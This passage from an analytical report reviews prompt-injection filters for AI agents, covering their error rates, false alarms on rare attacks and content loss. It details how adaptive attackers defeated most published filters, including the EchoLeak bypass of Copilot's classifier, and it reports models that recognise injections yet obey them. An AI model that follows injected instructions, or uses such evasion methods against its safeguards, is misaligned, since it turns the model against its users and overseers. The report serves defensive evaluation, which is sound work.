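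Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also use attention, but they train a classifier on it. Their filter, Rennervate, labels each token as injected or clean and deletes the injected ones. They report that it outperformed 15 other defences across five models. It needs access to the internals of the model it protects, so a company that rents a closed model cannot use it. PISanitizer can run its small open model in front of a closed one, as Geng and colleagues did when they tested it with GPT-5.

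### Removing sentences that do not fit the task

SONAR, which Datta, Umble and colleagues present in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), uses a much smaller classifier instead of a chat model. The classifier takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It cannot carry out an instruction because it only produces probabilities.

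SONAR splits the untrusted text into sentences and compares each sentence Sᵢ with the trusted instruction I:

aᵢ = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

If the instruction is to summarise a document, a sentence about a company's revenue neither follows from it nor contradicts it, so aᵢ and cᵢ are both close to zero. A sentence that tells the model to drop the summary and do something else should have a low aᵢ and a high cᵢ. For each sentence, SONAR adds up how unusual the two values are for that document, and it flags the sentence if the total is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. It also flags any sentence that reads like a command. It then extends the selection to neighbouring sentences that fit the task poorly or are close in meaning to a suspicious one. Finally, it deletes all the selected sentences and joins the rest in their original order.

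With SONAR filtering the input, each of four kinds of attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B on at most 1.9% of 208 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of short everyday tasks. On BIPIA, a benchmark with more varied material, the filter reduced attack success from 32.5% to 2.0% for emails, from 32.0% to 0% for summaries, and from 83.0% to 15.0% for code. Code isn't made of sentences, and Datta and colleagues say SONAR sometimes deletes too much of it. The filter took between 42 and 325 milliseconds per prompt on average, depending on the attack.

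Datta and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its result appeared anywhere in the model's reply. They object to earlier tests that checked only how the reply began, because a model can do its proper task first and then obey the attacker. When they rescored SecAlign, a method that trains models to resist injection, the simplest attack succeeded 38.0% of the time. Most of the PISanitizer results rely on the weaker check. But Geng and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the output followed the injection in some attacks, and those attacks still succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time, so the large fall in attack success is probably real.

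### The same filter on different tests

Developers compare their own filter with older ones, so the published papers contain several tests of the same product by different teams.

| Filter | Who tested it, and on what | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Liu and colleagues (its developers), seven language tasks | At most 7% | About 0% |
| DataSentinel | Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 48.8% | 0.1% |
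| DataSentinel | Geng and colleagues, long documents | 0% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | Li and Liu, mixed prompts | 2.9% | 73.2% |
| PromptGuard | Geng and colleagues, long documents | 50% to 99% | 0% |

DataSentinel went from nearly perfect detection to missing half the attacks, and then to flagging every document. It may flag long documents because a model trained to be easily distracted fails to repeat its secret key after any long text, whether or not the text contains an attack. PromptGuard, by contrast, flagged almost nothing. Geng and colleagues point out that an injection is hard to notice in a long document because it is such a small part of the text.

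PromptArmor also did worse on long documents. Geng and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4o, which had made almost no errors on AgentDojo. On government reports, this version reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 97% to 44%. On questions about encyclopaedia articles, the rate fell only from 66% to 53%.

Each of these teams had its own filter to promote and may not have set up rival products as well as their developers would have. That could explain some of the differences, but a customer may not set them up perfectly either. An error rate applies to the texts and settings tested, so a retailer would need error rates measured on complaints, which none of these tests used.

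### What a detector's score tracks

Catching an injection prevents no harm if the model would have ignored it, so a detector's score doesn't necessarily mean that an input is dangerous, though people usually read it that way. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) examines whether detectors are better at finding successful attacks or failed ones.

They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. They then tested five detection methods that read a model's internal activity, comparing the scores for successful attacks, and separately for unsuccessful ones, with those for the same 1,000 harmless inputs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives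 1.

PIShield, a classifier trained to detect injections, scored 0.898 on the attacks that failed against Qwen and 0.637 on those that succeeded. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. Each method showed the same pattern on Gemma as it had on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for both a detector and the model to recognise, so the model refuses it, while a subtle one may be harder to recognise and more likely to work.

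A model can recognise an attack without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of a smaller Qwen model in which a probe flagged 634 turns that contained an injection. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

A filter's detection rate can overstate how much it reduces the number of successful attacks. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks would succeed without a filter. A filter that catches 10 of those 20 and all of the other 80 has a detection rate of 90%, but it only halves the number of attacks that succeed.

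The study covers two fairly small models and one prompt format, and Gupta and Tembey had to adapt some of the methods. They note that differences in wording or length could explain part of the pattern. They did not test classifiers that read only the text, such as PromptGuard, but those also learn from labels that record whether an attack is present, so they could easily have the same weakness. A tester can avoid this problem by measuring attack success after filtering, as Shi and colleagues did. DataSentinel reduced attack success from 54.5% to 38.6% on AgentDojo, much less than catching half of the contaminated inputs might suggest.

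### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector with excellent error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because almost all mail is harmless. In a hypothetical example, a company receives one million messages, 100 of which contain an injection. Its detector catches 99% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages, so it flags 99 injections and 9,999 harmless messages.

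| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 messages with an injection | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector, which its supplier can truthfully call 99% accurate, raises 10,098 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Checking them all would take an employee 168 hours at one minute each. One attack still gets through, and nobody will look for it among the 989,902 messages that passed.

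The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless message in 10,000, before half the alarms were real. PromptArmor with GPT-4o wrongly flagged 0.07% of clean inputs on AgentDojo, one of the lowest rates in these tests. At that rate, the company would still have about 700 false alarms, or seven for every real attack. Liu and colleagues warn that people who run applications may eventually abandon a detector that raises many false alarms.

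Small tests also cannot show that a filter's false positive rate is below 0.01%. If a filter flags none of n harmless texts, its actual rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Liu and colleagues drew 100 texts for each of their seven tasks. Even if a filter flagged none of 700 harmless texts, its rate could be 0.43%, or about 4,300 false alarms per million harmless texts. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless texts without a false alarm.

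### What filtering costs in lost content

When a detector blocks a document, the application loses all of it. Datta and colleagues give the example of a 50-page financial report discarded because of one injected sentence. Zhong and colleagues call this a denial of service. An attacker who cannot make the model follow injected instructions may still be able to stop it from reading a document that its user needs.

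A remover keeps the rest of the document, but its mistakes are harder to notice than a detector's. If it deletes harmless text, the model answers as if the message were complete, whereas someone can find and release a message that a detector has wrongly blocked.

Geng and colleagues measured this loss on long documents without any injections. In one task, a model without a filter always identified which of 30 encyclopaedia passages matched a summary. It was right 33% of the time after DataFilter, a remover built mainly for shorter texts, and 27% of the time after PromptLocate, which tries to pinpoint the injected passage. PISanitizer caused no loss on this task and deleted less than one token per clean document on average. When there was an attack, about a fifth of the tokens it deleted should have been kept, and the main model's score for completing code fell from 0.42 to between 0.35 and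 0.40.

A remover's threshold controls the trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving clean documents. Geng and colleagues tested a simpler version of PISanitizer that judged each token separately. With a strict threshold, 2% of attacks succeeded, but the score for answering questions about clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.54, while a loose threshold kept the score at 0.59 but let 16% of attacks succeed. The full version, which judges neighbouring tokens together, kept the score at 0.59 and let 1% succeed. A better design can therefore reduce the trade-off, at least on documents like these.

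But these documents contain few requests of their own. Geng and colleagues assume that the context is data and would not normally contain instructions. That is reasonable for a government report, but not for an inbox, where people constantly ask each other to do things. A filter that removes whatever a model might obey could remove the request an ordinary email was sent to make. Gupta and Tembey cite the AgentDyn benchmark, in which defences that looked effective on fixed tests also blocked helpful instructions from outside sources. PromptArmor may cope better because its model can compare a request with the user's task, but the model then has to judge which requests fit that task.

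SONAR deletes at least one sentence from any text of two or more sentences, even if it finds nothing suspicious, in case an attack is well hidden. On clean AlpacaFarm prompts, this lowered the score for doing the user's task by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points across five models. Datta and colleagues consider the loss negligible. But the texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so SONAR was often deleting a large part of them. By design, the score also excludes factual correctness, so it could miss some of the damage.

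The customer with the leaking kettle wrote two sentences, one describing the fault and one asking for a refund of the delivery charge and a replacement sent to another address. SONAR would have to delete exactly one of them, so the retailer's model would receive either the description of the fault or the customer's request, but not both.

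## What happens when attackers adapt to the filter

Most of the error rates above come from attacks that didn't change in response to the filter. A fraudster who wants the retailer's model to approve a false refund can read the reply, see that the attempt failed and try again with different wording. Nearly every filter does much worse when researchers test it against attacks that adapt in this way.

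### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures how well a filter recognises those attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can score well by picking up superficial features of their wording without recognising malicious intent. Developers also train filters on collections of known attacks, so the test may resemble the training data more than it resembles what a new attacker would write.

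Image recognition researchers met this problem earlier. Ma and colleagues recall that many defences against manipulated pictures looked strong in fixed tests but failed once attackers adapted. In a 2020 study, researchers then broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run their own adaptive tests.

Attackers succeeded more often when they could try again in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, and kept the scenarios, models and scoring the same in both comparisons. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker could read the defender's replies and try again for up to 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded. The defender remembered nothing between rounds, so the attacker could not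 build trust over several rounds.

The defenders in that benchmark were language models, not input filters, so the figures do not describe any product in the previous section, but they do show how much a single-attempt test can miss. The result also depends on which models attack. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

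### Twelve defences and five filters

The main evidence on filters comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

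Five of the twelve were detectors from the previous section: Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and DataSentinel. The researchers tested the first four on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agents, and gave an automated attacker up to 800 attempts at each scenario. After each attempt, the attacker received the filter's verdict and its level of confidence. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

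The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column comes from the whole benchmark, not only the 80 scenarios.

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attacker | Median attempts to first success | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
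| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the only filter that hindered the adaptive attacker much, but with it the agent completed little more than half as many of its users' tasks as without it. PromptGuard had almost no effect on task completion, but it also stopped almost no attacks. The median numbers of attempts leave out scenarios that the attacker never broke, so they slightly understate the effort needed, but they are still far below the 800 attempts allowed.

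The choice of model matters as much as the choice of filter. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no filter. A supplier who tested any of these filters with that model could truthfully have reported an attack success rate of 0%, although the result was due entirely to the model. The adaptive attacker succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini alone, 75% with PromptGuard added and 49% with PIGuard added.

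DataSentinel, which checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key, was tested against a different attacker on a different benchmark. The attacker was a language model that was given the method section of DataSentinel's paper and trained on its earlier attempts. It had to get past the detector and make the application do another job, such as sorting spam when the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative. It got past the detector in every case, and the application did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Datta and colleagues also report that DataSentinel failed 100% of the time in an adaptive example.

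DataSentinel's result is more striking because Liu and colleagues designed it with adaptive attackers in mind and had found almost no misses in their own adaptive tests.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences. They generally tested each defence the way its original paper did, with the attack they thought most likely to work, so the numbers come from different conditions. They also did not adjust the filters to a false positive rate that a business could accept. PIGuard partly resisted the attacks, but it might resist less if it were loosened enough to let the agent do its work.

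They still see a use for detectors, which are easy to install and can block "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". The table supports this for PIGuard, which stopped the fixed attack completely. PIGuard would probably block someone who copies a well-known injection from the internet into a complaint form, and many real attackers may try no harder than that.

### People against the same filters

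Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Entrants could see the agent's steps and whether each attempt had worked, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. Each challenge had at least one successful entrant.

Human entrants and the automated attacker both tried 29 of the scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them, and the entrants together succeeded in all of them. The best individual entrant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the automated attacker, so much of the entrants' combined advantage came from their number and variety.

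The same contest also yields very low success rates when success is measured per submission. In the challenges that used the second version of PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3% against one running on GPT-5 Mini. Both agents count as broken when success is measured per scenario.

Submission rates can also make a filter look harmful. Without PromptGuard, only 9.3% of submissions against the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded, less than half the rate with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The gap may instead reflect who took part, since anyone could enter, beginners could submit any number of failed attempts, and different people may have attacked the two versions.

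### Agreement between separate teams

Earlier work had produced similar results to those of Nasr and colleagues. In April 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences for agents and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

A third set of results needs more caution. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard and two other defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on all of them, so the researchers used 40 cases they already knew to be vulnerable. They also reported only the most successful adaptive attack against each defence.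 Some of the gap therefore comes from the choice of cases, and 50% is not an estimate of how often PIGuard would fail across the whole benchmark.

The rates differ widely between these studies, as expected given their different models, tasks and attackers. But PIGuard and DataSentinel have now each performed poorly in tests by separate teams, so a single unfair test is unlikely to explain the results.

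### When the web page changes form

When an attacker places text on a web page, the filter may never receive the page in the form a person sees. Software can give a model the page's HTML code, a simplified text version called Markdown, a structured description of the page's contents called an accessibility tree, or a screenshot. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of format affects detection.

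The team, which includes researchers at Perplexity, a company with its own browser agent, built 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website. Without this pairing, a detector can score well by learning that attacked pages tend to cover different topics from clean ones.

Detectors caught fewer injections in Markdown, even though Chen and colleagues had checked that the full injection survived the conversion. Detection fell by about 4 percentage points for blatant attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for three other kinds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single text form and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three forms counted. An organisation could run all three checks, though each would add false alarms.

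False alarms were already common. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML but 7.40% in Markdown. A supplier's false-alarm rate for HTML is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a product that gives its filter Markdown.

The researchers then let an automated attacker revise the injections. It had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, and after every failure it received feedback on how the agent had behaved and which part of the goal was still missing. Against seven agents without a filter, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%.

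Chen and colleagues repeated the test on one of these agents, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first.

| Measure | No filter | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the original injection succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Tasks broken within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Tasks broken within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Users' tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

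BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but it lowered the success rate of an attacker with 64 attempts by only about nine percentage points. It also slowed the attacker, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, with each task the attacker never broke counted as 64 attempts. That could matter if someone is watching for failed attempts.

The filter helped more when the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, than when the attacker only needed it to give a false answer. For attacks that needed a change, the filter lowered the success rate after 64 attempts from 82.13% to 66.67%. But in 182 of the 194 of those attacks that succeeded against the filtered agent, the agent also finished its user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

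Of the 862 successful attacks on the filtered agent, 14 worked even though the filter had caught the page. Some of these worked because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task, and blocking the page did that.

Chen and colleagues ran this test on a filter they had built. Developers have little reason to exaggerate their own product's failures, so the result deserves more trust than a favourable one from them would.

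### Filters that did well in their developers' tests

Some developers report much better results under adaptive attack. PISanitizer, the remover that looks for text drawing a small model's attention, is the clearest example. Geng and colleagues designed six attacks against it, four by hand and two with an optimisation program. They assumed an attacker who knew how PISanitizer worked. The attacks succeeded on 35% to 82% of documents without a defence and on 0% to 4% with PISanitizer.

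The test was fairly narrow. It used one set of questions about encyclopaedia articles and one small open-weight model, and the hand-made attacks did not change after they failed. For one of the optimised attacks, the program had to make the injection both persuasive and inconspicuous, and Geng and colleagues found that these aims conflicted. They take this as a sign that PISanitizer puts attackers in a real dilemma. They may be right, but the program may also not have been good enough at finding injections that met both aims.

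A later paper, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to prefer the second explanation. It tested eight defences with an attacker that revised its injections according to whether the defence had removed them or the model had ignored them. In one test, attacks against PISanitizer succeeded 86% of the time. *PIArena* also gave attackers more realistic goals, such as inserting an advertisement or a false error message that suited the document, so adaptation may not account for the whole difference. Overlapping teams at Pennsylvania State University wrote the two papers, so the second is a frank correction but not an independent check.

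BASIS has a more mixed record. It uses the protected model's attention to predict whether the text contains an injection and whether the model would obey it, and rejects the text only if it predicts both. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, gave an attacker access to the scores behind these predictions and tried four adaptive attacks. For three of them, the filter blocked every attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The fourth succeeded in 24.0% of cases, up from 0.6% for attacks that had not adapted but well below the 90.0% it would have reached without the filter.

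These figures come from 50 samples for each attack, all from one model and one task. The 24.0% is 12 successes out of 50, so the rate for similar samples could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

*MINE* (2026), which describes a filter that judges how relevant each passage is to the task, reports similarly mixed results. The filter's developers wrote an attack with full knowledge of the filter and its settings. It succeeded 4.76% of the time on ordinary passages and 23.20% on long documents. Most of the rival defences they tested either let far more attacks through or discarded so much text that the model could no longer answer its user's questions. The attacker in this test used one fixed design and did not adjust it after failures.

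All of these favourable results come from the people who built the filters. That doesn't make them false, and Nasr and colleagues encourage developers to attack their own defences because they are often best placed to find weaknesses. But developers who find a successful attack will usually repair the filter before publishing, so the attacks left in the paper are those the finished filter withstands. Until an outside team has tried to break the filter, a low attack success rate in such a paper is best read as a sign that the filter is worth testing further.

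### Do the attackers know too much?

A company could object that real criminals lack the access these attackers had. Outsiders can't see the filter's confidence score, and they can't send 800 messages to the same mailbox without attracting attention. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately set aside the resources an attack would need. They followed the usual practice in security of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

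The objection has some force for a private filter with a watchful operator. It has much less for PromptGuard, PIGuard or Protect AI's classifier, because anyone can download them. An attacker can run their own copy, see how it scores each attempt, and send only the message that gets through, so the company's logs would show just one ordinary-looking email.

The tests also suggest that keeping a defence's details secret makes a modest difference. One of the twelve defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions it takes anyway. An attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one that knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95%.

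The attacker in AutoDojo had even less information. Ma and colleagues assumed that it did not know which defence was in place, if any, and learned only whether an injection had worked. This is plausible for a thief who redirects payments, since the thief sees the money that arrives but not the failed attempts. The attacker also had a small budget. In the worst case, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeed.

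That is a good deal lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found, although the two tests used different models and scenarios. A weaker attacker probably succeeds less often, and a company that hides its filter's scores, limits repeated attempts and reads its logs should see fewer successful attacks than these papers report. But 28% is still far from zero. Only one of the five defences that had looked strong in the same fixed test resisted the adaptive attacker, and it limits which tools the agent may use instead of filtering its input.

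Attackers can also need far fewer attempts than the limit of 800. Those who beat PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 46 attempts, which a patient person could spread over a few weeks and several accounts.

### A filter evaded in a commercial product

Laboratory tests cannot show whether a large company's filter would do any better in daily use. EchoLeak is the best-known case in which one did not. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to send back internal information, without the employee clicking on anything.

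Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections of this kind, but the researchers' email got past it. The researchers also had to bypass other safeguards that should have stopped information from leaving. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and said that no customers had been affected.

The case shows that a filter in a major product could fail against skilled people who studied it. The failure rate is unknown because nobody published how many attempts the classifier had stopped. The statement about harm comes from the vendor, the only party able to search its systems for earlier attacks.

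Chen and colleagues give a broader view of what outsiders attempted in 2026. They collected injections from live websites and sorted them by type of attack, place on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. Attacks that try to give the model a new role grew from 21.4% of the total in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. A filter trained on the 2025 attacks would have had no examples of some of the 2026 ones.

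This does not prove that website owners were adapting to any particular filter. Styles of injection change for other reasons too, and few of the original injections worked on modern agents. Chen and colleagues also found only pages that a classifier flagged or that matched one of 25 wording patterns, so their data would omit any injection that evaded both. The most successful attackers are the most likely to have written such injections.

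### What a failed attack proves

A single successful attack proves that a filter can fail, but testing cannot prove that a filter always works, because nobody can try every possible text. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "*fail to prove* that the defense is broken".

The 3/n rule for false alarms does not help here, because it assumes that the tested emails resemble the mail the filter will receive. A company can meet that assumption for false alarms by testing a random sample of its own inbox, but it cannot sample next year's attacks, because attackers choose what to send and avoid whatever has failed. Stopping all of 700 known attacks therefore puts no upper limit on the success rate of someone who writes a new one.

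A test can also find no vulnerabilities because the attacker was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injections, tried an existing program for adaptive attacks against various combinations of models and defences. In most of them, the program never achieved even a partial success to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out of its results rather than reporting them as a perfect score, noting that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It claims only that the method resists fixed attacks.

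Stopping a test too early has the same effect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds in which an automated attacker, acting as the user, tried to extract confidential information from a model. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds, then leaked almost everything. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have passed them.

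In the same study, a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is impressive, but it doesn't rule out an attack that nobody tried. To rule that out, a reviewer would need an argument based on how the control works, like the one for a parameterised query, which holds for any surname someone could type. The detectors and removers tested here have no such argument to support them.

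## The difference between reducing the risk and removing it

A filter that attackers can beat may still be worth having, because it stops careless attackers and slows down the others. But a claim to have "dealt with" prompt injection could mean that attacks succeed less often, that a successful attack does less harm, or that no attack can succeed. Each of these needs different evidence. The figures that AI developers publish for their agents are mostly about how often attacks succeed.

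### Three claims and the evidence for each

The table applies the three claims to the email assistant, whose owner wants to keep her calendar private.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed less often | "With our filter, fewer strangers' emails make the assistant give away the calendar" | Attack success rates for the same agent with and without the filter, against an adaptive attacker, with the number of attempts stated | Similar rates with and without the filter |
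| A successful attack does less harm | "A fooled assistant can send mail only to the owner's contacts" | A list of everything the assistant could do if an attacker chose its every word, and proof that the software enforces the limits | A harmful action that the list leaves out |
| No attack can succeed | "No email can make the assistant write to anyone outside the contacts" | An argument from the design that covers every possible text, and checks that the running software matches the design | A single success |

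A tester can find out what harm an injection could do without being good at writing injections. The tester can assume the model has already been fooled, enter the command an attacker would want, and see whether the software refuses it.

Frequency and harm can also change separately. Suppose attackers can fool a bookkeeping agent once in every 100 attempts. A filter that reduces this to once in 200 halves the number of successes but does not change the largest possible loss. A rule in the payment software that caps the total paid to new suppliers at £200 a day limits how much a fraudster posing as a new supplier can take, but attackers still fool the agent as often as before.

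The claim that no attack can succeed makes sense only for a specific harm. If the software blocks messages to strangers, no malicious email can make the assistant send the calendar to one. Such an email might still make the assistant produce a false summary or send the calendar to a colleague who should not see it.

### What developers report for whole agents

AI developers usually release each new model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model. Some cards give attack success rates for a whole agent, meaning the model together with the safeguards around it. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

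Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be chance, and the original safeguards may have done nothing for this model. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

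Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, depended heavily on what the agent was doing, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the agent used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later tests of this kind, so they are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

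Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a browser test with 129 environments. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and each environment allowed ten attempts. Anthropic ran every model alone and then with "auto mode", which adds a screen for injections in incoming content and a classifier that blocks actions it labels dangerous.

| Model | Model alone: attempts, environments | With auto mode: attempts, environments |
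|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The 3.70% for Opus 5 is a share of attempts. Counted by environment, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of cases.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a similar test with 110 environments. Without auto mode, 29 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, 21 of them through older models that answer some requests in Fable 5.1's place. With auto mode, none succeeded. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

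OpenAI separates direct from indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by an automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Hidden text in a CV is an indirect attack, so a supplier who quoted only the 0.05% to a company worried about such text would be giving it the wrong number.

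An outside test by the security company Gray Swan put the three models in the opposite order from OpenAI's indirect test, in which Luna had the best result. Gray Swan collected attacks from a public competition and ran them against many developers' models. In the results Anthropic published in July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

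In the larger version of the same benchmark that Anthropic used in September, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any model from another developer, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so the 9.2% could be for the model alone or for a whole agent.

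### How much of the reduction comes from screening

The browser results cannot show how well auto mode screens input, because Anthropic did not publish separate rates for its two layers. The screening might catch nearly everything, or it might miss many attacks that the other layer then blocks.

Auto mode makes a large difference. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 environments without it and in only one with it. The zero for Opus 5 is therefore partly due to a better model, but the added layers achieved almost the same result with a much weaker one.

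Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran this test, always screens incoming content, even when auto mode is off, so no customer uses the "model alone" setting. A customer who leaves auto mode off gets the screening without the action classifier, and the browser tests give no rate for that combination.

Tests on coding and on computer use, where the agent works through a graphical interface, do measure the screening alone. Anthropic calls these screening tools "probes". An automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table combines the results Anthropic published in July with those it published in September for a stronger version of the attacker.

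| Test | Without input screening: attempts, scenarios | With input screening: attempts, scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding, July | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, July | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, July | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use, July | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker, September | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
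| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker, September | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Screening lowered the share of successful attempts in every row, by between a fifth and four fifths. It had less effect on the number of scenarios the attacker eventually broke. With the stronger attacker, screening stopped about 80% of the attempts that would have succeeded against Opus 5, yet the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. A report could therefore accurately describe the filter as preventing 80% of successful attacks or as protecting none of the scenarios.

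The same screening helped Sonnet 5 much less. Sonnet 5 resisted far more attacks on its own, and perhaps the ones that still succeeded were subtle enough to get past the screening too. Gupta and Tembey's finding that some detectors are worst at catching the attacks that work would fit this explanation, but the card includes no test of it. Whatever the reason, a supplier who measures a filter's benefit with one model cannot assume that customers using another will get the same benefit.

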